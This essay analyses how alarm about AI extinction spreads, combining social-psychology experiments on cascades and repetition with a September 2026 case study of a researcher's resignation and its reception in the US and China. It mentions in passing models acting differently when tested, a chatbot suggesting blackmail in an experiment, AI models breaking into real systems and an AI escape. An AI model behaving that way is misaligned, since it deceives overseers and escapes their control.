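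The urn game also leaves out much of what makes AI risk hard to judge. Its players know how reliable a single ball is as evidence, and the experimenter knows the right answer, but nobody knows how reliable an engineer's hunch about extinction is. The early experiments used short sequences of guesses, small payments and mostly students, although *Information Cascades* reports one with professionals from financial markets.

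### Popularity in an artificial music market

Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), tested copying on a much larger scale. They set up a website where 14,341 participants could download songs they had never heard. Some chose without knowing what others had chosen, while the rest could see how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song. All the groups started with the same songs and couldn't see each other's counts, so a song's quality could not explain why it became a hit in one group and failed in another.

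Stronger social influence widened the gap between hits and failures and made it harder to predict which songs would be hits. The best songs seldom flopped and the worst seldom became hits, but a song in between could reach almost any level of success. The researchers later repeated the experiment with participants from quite different demographics and got similar results.

The music market experiment is the best experimental support for Kuran and Sunstein's suggestion that similar groups, such as American and Chinese developers, can end up with different opinions by chance. But chance had limits in the experiment, because quality still mattered for the best and worst songs. If strong evidence works like a very good song, a well-supported danger should eventually get attention in both countries. The evidence on extinction from AI is much more disputed, so chance could have more influence on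 opinions about it.

In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the experimenters reversed the songs' true popularity ranking and showed the result to 12,207 participants. Over time, the false popularity became real for most songs, but not for the market as a whole. An availability entrepreneur may therefore be able to win followers for a belief merely by making it look popular.

However, choosing a song is a matter of taste, and downloading one has almost no consequences. People may copy strangers' taste in music more readily than they adopt strangers' views on whether a technology will kill everyone, and an engineer who changes their mind about AI may also have to change jobs.

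### Repetition

In the basic experiment on repetition, participants read a set of statements, usually trivia that few of them could check from memory. Later they rate how true each statement in a second set seems, and some of these are repeated from the first. They tend to rate the repeated statements as truer than the new ones, a result known as the illusory truth effect.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, it found that repeating a statement raised its truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an average repeated statement would seem truer than about 64% of comparable new ones, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

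Several of their more detailed results bear on warnings about AI:

- News headlines gained only 0.17 standard deviations from repetition, less than half as much as ordinary statements. Most people meet warnings about AI as headlines.
- In studies that tested people more than a week after the first reading, the effect was still 0.25, and it was not significantly smaller than in same-day tests.
- Asking people to judge whether a statement was true when they first saw it reduced the effect to 0.10. Earlier research suggests that this protection fades after about two days.
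- General warnings that some statements might be false made no clear difference. Telling people that a particular statement was false worked much better, and on average they then rated it as less true than a new one.

Expertise offers limited protection against the effect. According to Ye and colleagues, earlier experiments found it even in people who knew the relevant facts and in people with an incentive to be accurate. An AI researcher who evaluates every argument on first reading may be less susceptible, but few people read the news that way.

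But repetition alone probably can't drive a cascade for long. EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Illusory truth effect* describes a 2020 study that repeated statements up to 27 times. Perceived truth rose most the second time people saw a statement, and later repetitions added only a little. Most people who follow the subject will have heard the extinction claim many times by the hundredth essay, but that essay could still matter if it reaches new readers or changes what people feel safe saying.

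People also differ in how much repetition makes a claim seem true to them. *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time* (De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues, 2025) found that these differences were fairly stable, based on 108,600 judgements from 543 people in five sessions over more than a month. A cascade may therefore start with the people whom repetition influences most easily.

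Researchers disagree about whether repetition increases belief in claims that seem absurd. Udry and Barber (2024), in *The illusory truth effect*, conclude that it does so even for implausible claims. Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which repetition did not reliably increase belief in extremely implausible claims. Hearing about superintelligence more often may therefore not persuade developers who consider it impossible.

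Almost all of this research comes from Europe and North America. Ye and colleagues counted only one article from Asia among the 99 in the meta-analysis. The effect probably exists in China too, since the usual explanation, that familiar statements are easier to process, isn't specific to Western readers, but its size there is much less certain.

### Enforcing a view one does not hold

A reputational cascade requires people to say things they don't believe. The psychologist Solomon Asch showed in 1951 that many people will. When everyone else in the room gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, 74% of his participants gave the same answer at least once. In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (2009), Willer, Kuwabara and Macy tested whether people would also pressure others to conform.

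In one experiment, 52 American students rated three samples of non-alcoholic wine. Two samples came from the same bottle, and the third was the same wine with vinegar added. Each student first saw ratings from four other tasters, who were actually simulated by a computer. These tasters praised one of the identical samples and rated the other even lower than the one with vinegar. More than half of the students then also rated the second identical sample below the first. A fifth simulated taster disagreed with the other four and gave both identical samples the same high rating.

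The students next graded each other's skill as tasters. Those who had conformed gave the dissenter lower grades than they gave their fellow conformists when the grades were public, but higher grades when they were anonymous. Apparently they knew the dissenter had a point but punished him publicly to make their own conformity look sincere.

A second experiment replaced the wine with an academic text that the physicist Alan Sokal had written as deliberate nonsense. The experimenters told 76 students that a prize-winning Harvard philosopher had written it. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, students gave it an average of 1.56 in private and 2.73 in public, after four simulated readers had praised it. Again, those who went along with the praise judged a dissenter more harshly in public than in private.

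This makes public attacks a poor guide to what the attacker believes. Someone who attacks a colleague's view may share it, whether they are an American researcher scolding a colleague for doubting that AI could kill everyone or a Chinese engineer mocking a colleague for fearing it. Outsiders are likely to misread both. In *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan summarise the argument that people who enforce a norm look more sincere than bystanders, even though they are more likely to have privately deviated from it.

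The effect also seems to depend on some uncertainty. In a pilot with 18 participants, the simulated tasters praised the vinegar wine itself, and the students refused to agree. The sample is tiny, but the result makes sense because people can taste vinegar for themselves. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction that way, so a group should find it easier to impose a view about whether the risk is high or low.

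Social pressure can also keep people conforming to an opinion after most of them have stopped holding it. *Social conformity under evolving private preferences* (Duffy and Lafky, 2021) reports this result from an experiment in which an unpopular opinion gradually became the private view of the majority.

Outside the laboratory, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) found in *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* that a large sample of American adults vastly underestimated how many others behaved in climate-friendly ways or thought people should. Correcting this mistake made them more willing to act. So a false impression of what others think can hold people back on a real political issue, and accurate information can partly undo this effect. But the American public had already discussed climate change for decades, and the participants risked much less by speaking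 up than an employee who contradicts a chief executive.

### Messages about AI risk

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest experiments on AI-risk messages, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In three experiments between February and June 2024, they showed three groups of people five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, the second about its present harms and the third about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

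Noah Wilson, who hopes to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a much smaller pilot to find out which arguments work best. Each participant read one of four texts: an account of experts' concerns, an explanation of how an AI might interpret its goals too literally, an analogy for superintelligence, or a story about gradual loss of control.

| | Hoes and Gilardi | Wilson |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10,800 people in the US and UK, from an online panel | 100 people in the US: 20 friends and relatives, 80 from an online panel |
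| Time spent on the message | Five headlines and short introductions | About three minutes |
| Control group | Yes, saw no headlines | None |
| What participants rated | How likely AI was to cause various outcomes, among other things | How much the text had changed their own views |
| Main result | Existential concern rose by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale | 79% said they had become more concerned |
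| Later follow-up | None reported | None reported |

The quarter-point rise appeared in both experiments that used the five-point scale. It was weaker on a ten-point scale, where it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. Some of the rise may reflect general alarm about AI. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines also raised ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. Since the control group read nothing, the effect of reading about extinction is hard to separate from the effect of reading any bad news about AI.

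The results mostly count against the complaint that warnings about extinction distract people from AI's present harms. Participants remained more worried about present harms than about existential ones, even after reading the extinction headlines. In the second experiment, those headlines did lower the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of ten, but the effect was just short of significance after correction and did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

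But although people can worry about two risks at once, a regulator can't spend the same money on both. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), points out that the experiments don't show how talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and political agendas. Kuran and Sunstein were mainly concerned with this kind of distraction, such as the spending that followed Love Canal.

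Wilson found that 52% of those who read the superintelligence analogy said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. Each text had about 25 readers, so this is about 13 people, with a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way. He also asked people directly how the text had affected them, which can encourage them to report an effect out of politeness, especially if they are friends or relatives. The study had no control group, so it can't show how many would have said the same after reading any serious article about AI.

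Wilson thinks the pilot confirms that short texts can change public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi provide better evidence for that claim, but they found a much smaller change than his 79% suggests.

Wilson came close to testing an informational cascade with one of his four texts. It relied heavily on other people's opinions, including those of the thousand technology leaders who signed the 2023 pause letter and 2,700 AI researchers who answered a survey, while the other three explained the danger itself. If readers mainly follow apparent experts, the text about experts should have worked best. Wilson found no statistically significant difference between the four, but he had so few readers that he could easily have missed a real one. In conversation, he had found that appeals to experts persuaded some people more than others.

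### From single links to a whole cascade

Repetition is the best-supported link in the cascade. Many research teams have found that it has an effect, though a small one. The evidence on popularity is also strong because it comes from thousands of people making real choices, though only about music. Copying in urn games is well established too, but people copy less consistently than the theory predicts. The evidence that people enforce norms they privately reject relies most on small student samples and low stakes. Participants in the wine-tasting experiment risked little more than embarrassment, which is much less than a researcher risks if a promotion is at stake.

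Good evidence for each step would not prove that the whole process works. In an availability cascade, alarmed people have to alarm others. Hoes and Gilardi's participants never saw each other's answers, so their results can't show how far a headline's effect would spread. Suppose a headline alarms 100 people, and each alarmed person alarms an average of 0.5 others. The total will level off at 200. If each alarms 0.9 others, it will reach 1,000, and if each alarms more than one, it will keep growing until no one is left to persuade. An effect of a quarter of a point on a five-point scale is compatible with any of these outcomes.

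Experts would be harder to study than the public. Those who work on large models have usually met the main arguments already, so researchers can no longer observe the effect of a first or second exposure. They also know many of their colleagues' views, so simulated colleagues would be less convincing to them than to the wine tasters. Nobody knows whether AI will destroy humanity, so experimenters could show that experts had copied each other but not that they had copied a mistake.

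Experts also give reasons for their views. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts, asking what they found most implausible in a text they were given and what misconceptions they saw about catastrophic risk. One respondent wrote that "the current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Others said that people wrongly rule out catastrophe, or that they imagine a rogue machine when the greater danger is slow damage to society. Kuran and Sunstein expect people with firm information of their own to resist a cascade, but these answers don't show whether the respondents worked out their views themselves or picked them up from colleagues.

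Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Wilson recruited participants in China, so their results are weak evidence of how a Chinese engineer would respond to the same texts, particularly if the warning came from an American company the engineer distrusts.

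## How the warnings of September 2026 spread in the United States and in China

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Within about a day his warning had reached readers in the United States and in China, and the two audiences reacted very differently. Because both heard the same claims at almost the same time, their reactions allow a comparison of how alarm about AI spreads, though only a rough one, since the two countries also differed in many other ways.

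### The post and its audience

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. He wrote that both companies were racing to build a superintelligence that improves itself and were "gambling with our lives". According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, he had chosen Anthropic for its reputation on safety and moved to safety research there a week before he quit.

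Other researchers had resigned with similar messages and far smaller audiences.

| Who resigned | When | From | Views of the post on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | OpenAI | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | February 2026 | Anthropic | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | September 2026 | Anthropic | More than 100 million within days |

These figures come from *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an article in the business magazine Fortune. X counts a view each time a post appears on a user's screen, so one person can add several views without reading the post. The totals also cover different periods. Leike's post may have had two years to collect its 6.1 million views, while Coxon's passed 100 million in less than a day, according to *Anthropic研究员辞职刷屏，4天7位AI大牛警告，AI或灭绝人类？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿.

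*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog post, reports that Jacob's post had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times Leike's figure. On those numbers, the post gained fewer than 20 million views a day on average after its first day. Most of the views therefore came before Amodei and many of the politicians had responded, so their responses can't be the main reason it spread on X.

Well-known accounts probably helped the warnings spread. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* lists the investor Bill Ackman, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and the commentators Alex Berenson and Krystal Ball among those who expressed concern. They have little in common politically, and their followers would otherwise rarely see a post by a pretraining researcher.

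### What Coxon's colleagues confirmed

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet for controlling a superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026) reported his reply the next day in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% unless governments regulate or the laboratories slow down together.

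In his most quoted sentence, Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger and Benton build AI themselves, so they could confirm directly that people in their position believe this. Their agreement is much weaker evidence that AI will kill anyone, because colleagues who read the same papers and talk to each other every day don't form their judgments independently.

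The post added few facts about the danger. Coxon later told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He did report one finding from his own work: models now detect when researchers are testing them, and this affects their answers. Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) quotes him as saying it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" of how AI would end humanity.

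The fears also predated the post. In AI Impacts' October 2023 survey, the median researcher already gave AI at least a 5% chance of causing human extinction or a similar disaster. Axios reported that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, had warned of a frightening, uncontrollable phase in AI a few days before Coxon's post, so they can't have been copying it.

Social pressure may have changed more than belief. Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers chose their words carefully with the press but shared his fear in private. If he is right, they had been falsifying their knowledge in Kuran and Sunstein's sense, and his post made it easier to stop. But the pressure can also reverse. After Anthropic's head of alignment science and then its chief executive publicly agreed with Coxon, an engineer there who thought the risk was tiny had less reason to say so.

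### Politicians and Amodei's call

Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had asked for an international treaty on superintelligence. Barack Obama urged Democrats to focus on AI risk, and Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. Sanders had already been campaigning on the subject for months, so Coxon gave him an audience but didn't change his view.

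Other officials resisted the warnings. Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that the Pentagon had rejected the warning by 10 September. On 14 September, President Trump said that attempts to slow AI were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, four days after the resignation. He had already said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. He wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were the attack on Hugging Face in July and the prospect that AI will soon improve itself without human help. He also predicted that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers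 slowed down. Demis Hassabis, formerly the head of Google DeepMind, joined Altman and Musk in agreeing.

By Amodei's account, evidence from the summer changed his mind, and the resignation affected at most the timing of his essay. Outsiders cannot check this. Either way, he acted as an availability entrepreneur, because he used an already widely discussed subject to promote a programme that included restrictions on chip sales to China. paddo was unimpressed that a chief executive could agree with the whistleblower and then publish a plan to keep building.

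### Why this warning and not an earlier one

Lichtenberg thinks an availability cascade may have occurred. Early posts can become visible enough, for trivial reasons such as the timing of an algorithm, that people take the attention itself as a sign that the claim is serious. He accepts that Coxon is not more credible than Sharma just because he reached more people.

The main rival explanation is that people were responding to new evidence. Besides the Hugging Face attack, Noahpinion points out that an AI had just solved one of the most important open problems in mathematics. In the week of the resignation, Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. This evidence explains insiders' growing worry well, but it explains the timing of the public's reaction less well. The escape in July was more dramatic, and the letter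 that more than 1,100 AI employees signed that month drew a much smaller response. However, people may react only after several incidents.

Lichtenberg also describes a public that was already angry about data centres. Three polling and tracking organisations found that American opinion turned against them in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, 77% worried about electricity prices, and at least 71% in two other polls opposed having one near their home. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning and Coxon after it had turned, which is consistent with this anger helping the warnings spread. But people can worry about electricity prices without believing that AI will kill them. Anger over data centres may have made people more willing to believe the worst about AI companies, and polling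 the same people on both subjects could show whether it did.

A third explanation is that campaigners had already been spreading such warnings. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes how groups began paying and training online creators to talk about AI risk. One eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required participants to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects. ControlAI, a British group, drew about 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel over 2025 and early 2026, but 1.6 million for one paid collaboration with a popular creator.

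These campaigners understood availability well. One of them, Drew Spartz, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail, and hardly anyone watched it. He then replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, using a detail from the same research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Still, the biggest paid successes in the article drew audiences about a hundredth the size of Coxon's, and the campaign had not obviously worked by the spring. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, had found that the public ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI.

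Coxon may have been more convincing than his predecessors. He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and said he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Most of the earlier critics at Google had left after years and kept their shares. Giving up money is good evidence that someone is sincere, but no evidence that they are right. But few of the people who saw the post in its first hours can have known about the shares.

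Chance probably played a part too, as it did in the success of middling songs in the artificial music market that Salganik and his colleagues built. Resignation posts differ from songs, but the public saw only one of the ways events could have gone. If the same post had appeared on a day when Ackman and Yang were not looking, it might have done no better than Sharma's. The summer's incidents seem the best explanation for why insiders were alarmed, and anger and campaigning for why politicians listened, but neither explains why one post among several very similar ones reached 100 million views.

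### Who calls the alarm a cascade or a sales pitch

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who has long argued that fears of AI are exaggerated, has done much to popularise Kuran and Sunstein's model. In *Availability Cascades*, he calls it the most important idea he has come across in 20 years. The essay does not mention AI, so anyone who cites it against Coxon has to apply it to AI themselves, and parts of it weaken their case. Andreessen writes that nobody can judge how important a topic is from the presence, size or absence of a cascade. He also counts startup founders among those who try to start cascades, which would cover excitement about AI as much as fear of it.

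Critics who do write about AI more often accuse the companies of acting deliberately. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares them with tobacco companies, which answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead draw attention to future catastrophes, so that present harms such as discrimination look small and only the makers of the technology seem able to control it. Kayser-Bril, who works for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, notes that no executive who called for a moratorium in 2023 kept to one, and that within months the president of the European Commission was repeating their language about extinction.

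His account of 2023 is plausible but relies on who benefited, and he concedes that executives more likely noticed that the story worked than agreed on it in secret. It fits September 2026 badly, because a company that talks about extinction to avoid regulation has miscalculated if the result is a bill that would send its researchers to prison. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi also suggest that such talk doesn't crowd out concern about present harms, at least among ordinary readers.

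Another version of the charge is that the warnings help AI companies raise money and recruit staff. Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, an article from the news agency AFP, relays the view that frightening warnings make AI look powerful just before Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, told the Los Angeles Times that doomsday scenarios help laboratories recruit "certain types of folks". Both motives could shape what companies say, but they can't explain why academics in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, who have no shares to sell, gave the same median estimate of the probability of extinction as industry researchers.

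Some academics doubt the arguments themselves. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims that often lacked support, and a tendency to treat machines as rivals with human motives. They think regulators should pay more attention to how companies build AI into society now. They searched two databases in September 2024, before any of the incidents that Amodei cites, and included only papers in English. They left out blogs, books and commentaries, where they acknowledge the debate largely takes place. Their review is a fair warning about the academic literature, but it is weak evidence about what Hubinger knows from testing models.

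Those who defend the alarm say it follows the evidence. Axios reported that the company insiders its journalists had spoken to over several months were becoming visibly more frightened, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the alarm is marketing. It also stressed that the researchers were not describing today's systems as an imminent threat. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AFP the same, and said that human misuse was the bigger risk for the next year or two. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety, denied that campaigners raise the alarm to help the AI companies, though he worries that many campaigners are too close to them.

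The other side has availability entrepreneurs too. Political funds backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump have attacked the "doomers", and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Each camp describes the other as an organised campaign and its own supporters as people who have looked at the facts. Both have organised campaigns, so the existence of one doesn't show which side is right about the risk.

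### The same warnings in Chinese media

Chinese state media passed the warnings on quickly and fairly faithfully. Huanqiu's *美研究员发出“末日警告”* (2026), on the Chinese-language site of the Global Times, summarised the Axios report on the evening of 9 September, Beijing time, roughly half a day after Coxon's post. It included Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% and a statement by Samuel Marks of Anthropic that more senior employees tend to worry more. It mentioned that some critics suspect the companies of hype, then gave Axios's reasons for doubting that. It included no Chinese rebuttal. Guangming Online, the site of another Party newspaper, republished the report the next morning, as a partial translation in Cowhig's *2026* (2026) shows.

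爱范儿 went further on 10 September and collected statements that seven insiders had made over four days, with links to their posts. It opened with a Silicon Valley joke that people leaving an ordinary technology job say they are off to their next adventure, while people leaving an AI company say they have stared into the abyss and will retire to write poetry. China blocks X, so most readers there could not have followed the links without special software, but they could read the quotations in Chinese. The warnings had drawn attention in China, according to *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. So when Chinese readers were later sceptical, it was not because they didn't know what the Americans had said.

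China's official tone changed after Amodei's essay. On 13 September the Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of provisions to contain China. The next day Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI (The Korea Times, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, 2026; ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) instead attributes a critical reply to the commerce ministry.

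The fear Guo objected to was at least partly fear of China, though foreign headlines could give the impression that Beijing had dismissed the danger of extinction as fearmongering. He was answering a question about an essay in which Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger" to the world. In an essay on AI dangers, also of 13 September, Chen Yixin left out extinction but took other threats from AI seriously. The order of events supports this reading, because the Global Times had published the extinction warnings without complaint four days earlier and attacked only when a warning came with export controls.

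Trump thought that the proposal to slow down AI development would give China the lead, while the Global Times thought that the same proposal would keep China behind. In both countries, people could reject it by saying that it helped the rival, without discussing whether AI is dangerous.

### How Chinese readers reacted

*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives the best view of Chinese social media. On 13 September Liu Shengyu (刘胜与), the DeepSeek researcher who does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and cheap, published a personal essay that went viral. He wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Several Chinese outlets covered the essay sympathetically, including the state-owned Yicai. The essay was still online five days later, and DeepSeek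 had neither supported it nor asked him to remove it.

Most commenters on Zhihu (a question-and-answer site), on Xiaohongshu and under the essay itself took Liu's side. Some called Amodei's talk of major risks worn-out alarmism, and others called Anthropic "techno-fascist". Zhang concludes that the Chinese who know the American AI community best are starting to see only hostility to China in it. The commenters had chosen to read a DeepSeek researcher's attack on Anthropic, so their near-unanimous agreement is weak evidence of what Chinese engineers as a whole think.

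Liu also sounds alarmed in his essay. He specialises in kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently, and he expects AI to write them as well as he does within six months to a year. He keeps working because other companies would replace him anyway, and he describes a world in which everyone is "fixated on destroying themselves". He fears that society will split between a few people with the best AI and everyone else. Coxon and Liu both describe a race that no participant can stop, but Coxon thinks it could kill everyone, while Liu thinks it could lead to a few companies ruling. Liu's readers already distrusted the companies he named.

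Journalists who spoke to people in China found similar attitudes. Lin wrote in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* (2026) that developers there regard the fear of losing control as an American problem and the American alarm as hypocrisy. Lily Kuo suggested in a New York Times report, which appeared in The Straits Times as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI simply by pulling the plug, cutting off the internet and arresting those responsible. Minval's Russian-language summary of the report, *Китай не боится «конца света» в сфере ИИ*, says one woman interviewed for it asked how anyone could convince the Party that something living in a computer was a threat when the Party can turn off a whole city's electricity.

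That confidence depends on the AI staying where the Party can reach it. A system that had copied itself to servers in other countries would survive a blackout in Shanghai, and the official governance framework describes AI that acquires outside resources and replicates itself.

Kuo's interviewees gave other reasons. Jie Cai of Tsinghua University said that people in the industry still see AI as being at a very early stage. A safety specialist at Concordia AI pointed to a Chinese tradition in which people and everything else, including AI, belong to one natural order, so the idea of a creation turning on its creator seems foreign. The tradition is real, but Huang Tiejun, Yi Zeng and the drafters of the governance framework still imagined AI turning on its creators. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) gives a simpler explanation, that Chinese companies have less computing power and so expect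 rapid self-improvement to be a long way off.

### The OpenClaw scare

Fear of AI did spread in China in the spring of 2026, when the state issued warnings about OpenClaw, the popular agent program. On 5 February the industry ministry's vulnerability database flagged relatively high security risks in some versions. In mid-March the national computer emergency team listed further dangers, including malicious plug-ins and agents that misread what users want. A week later came the Ministry of State Security's "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which got a million views on Xiaohongshu. According to AI Safety in China, WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on the emergency team's warning over 100,000 times.

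| | OpenClaw, spring 2026 | Extinction warnings, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the warning | Chinese government agencies | American researchers and executives |
| Danger | Leaked data, security flaws, misinformation | Death of everyone |
| What a reader could do | Change the settings or uninstall the program | Almost nothing |
| Official response | Advice for users, a draft guide, security tests | State media relayed the warnings, then attacked Amodei's essay |

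The scare shows that the Chinese public is not too optimistic about AI to be alarmed by it. Millions may have seen a warning, and many passed one on to people they knew, which takes more commitment than scrolling past a post. But the two cases differ in every row of the table, so nobody can tell how much the state's backing contributed. People might have shared practical advice about a program on their own computers no matter who wrote it.

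The agencies may also have influenced each other. Once one had issued a warning, officials elsewhere had a reason to issue their own to protect their reputations. But the agencies could equally have been responding to the same flaws, which were real. The gap of more than a month between the first two warnings is compatible with either explanation.

### Cascades under censorship

Research on Chinese censorship suggests how the state can affect a cascade. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 social media sites before censors could remove them, then checked later which had disappeared. Censors often tolerated harsh criticism of officials. They mostly removed posts connected with protests or other collective action, even when these supported the government.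 In 2014 the same researchers found this pattern again in an experiment in which they wrote their own posts and submitted them to 100 sites.

If censors still work this way, people in China can publish an essay on human extinction fairly safely, but not a petition about it. American employees could sign July's open letter, but a similar letter from employees at DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent would be the kind of collective action censors look for. So we can't infer much about how worried those employees are from the lack of such a letter.

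In 2017 King, Pan and Roberts estimated that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media posts a year. Most of these praise the country or change the subject, and they rarely argue with critics. The posts directly make a worry less available, because people are less likely to think of it when other topics fill their screens. This method also leaves fewer traces than deleting posts does.

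A state that wants to stop a topic from spreading has a much better chance if it acts early. In the earlier example of a hundred people with thresholds from 0 to 99, each person speaks once that many others have spoken. A censor who removes the first person's post before anyone reads it keeps the other 99 silent. If the censor acts after 50 have spoken, people have already learned that many of their neighbours are worried. Coxon's post got most of its views in about a day, so even a short delay at the start could have changed how it spread.

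The state can also start a cascade. In the second group, the next person needs to hear two voices and only one has spoken, so a report in People's Daily can be the second. Readers learn from such a report that the danger may be real and that discussing it is safe. An American newspaper gives its readers much less assurance of that kind, but they also need it much less.

When people on one side of a question are silent or censored, others misjudge how common that side's view is. Suppose half of a group finds a warning convincing and half does not. If nine out of ten of the convinced either say nothing or have their posts deleted, while all of the unconvinced speak, only 9% of the visible opinions support the warning. A newcomer who takes this at face value will think that almost everyone rejects it. The calculation is the same whether people are censored or stay silent for fear of what colleagues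 would say, so it applies to an American laboratory as well.

The foreign ministry's reply could have had this effect in September without anyone deleting a post. After 14 September, a Chinese engineer who publicly agreed with Amodei would have been siding with someone the government had just accused of fearmongering about China, while mocking him carried no risk. Many commenters were surely sincere, given Anthropic's accusations against Chinese companies and Amodei's statements about China, but insincere comments would have looked much the same.

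There is little direct evidence that censors shaped this debate. Liu broke off a sentence in his essay because he worried that it would not get past them, but he was describing communism, not the dangers of AI. State media had themselves printed the claim that AI could kill everyone. Censorship of the topic may have been light, and ordinary social and patriotic pressure may have influenced the debate more than censorship did.

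Access to more information might not have changed much either. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), David Yang and Yuyu Chen gave students in Beijing free tools to get around the internet controls for 18 months. Access alone had little effect on what the students read. When the researchers also encouraged students to visit foreign news sites, those students kept visiting them and changed their views, but they told others only a little of what they learned. An informational cascade depends on people passing information on, so a warning available only on X would probably have spread little in China, even among people who could open it.

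### Two very different publics

The contrast in September might be due more to what people in each country already thought about AI than to anything that happened that month, since a warning that confirms what people already suspect can become popular without a cascade. Qian's *China’s AI optimism isn’t what it seems* cites figures from Stanford's 2026 AI Index in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans.

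Qian doubts that the Chinese figure can be taken at face value. More than 24 million workers in China had lost their state-sector jobs by the end of 1999, and she argues that people learned from such upheavals that adapting was the only permissible response. Optimism and fear can then look the same on the surface, she says. Liu expects AI to overtake him but works on it anyway, which would fit her description, although he is young, well paid and free to say how he feels.

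The numbers on spread can't show whether Americans became more convinced than the Chinese. Views on X, views on Xiaohongshu and forwards on WeChat measure different acts, and people can share a warning because they find it ridiculous. Talking Points Memo's *Inside a Perfect Storm* notes that such claims had circulated in the American laboratories for years, and that what was new was the size of the reaction. The same was true in China.

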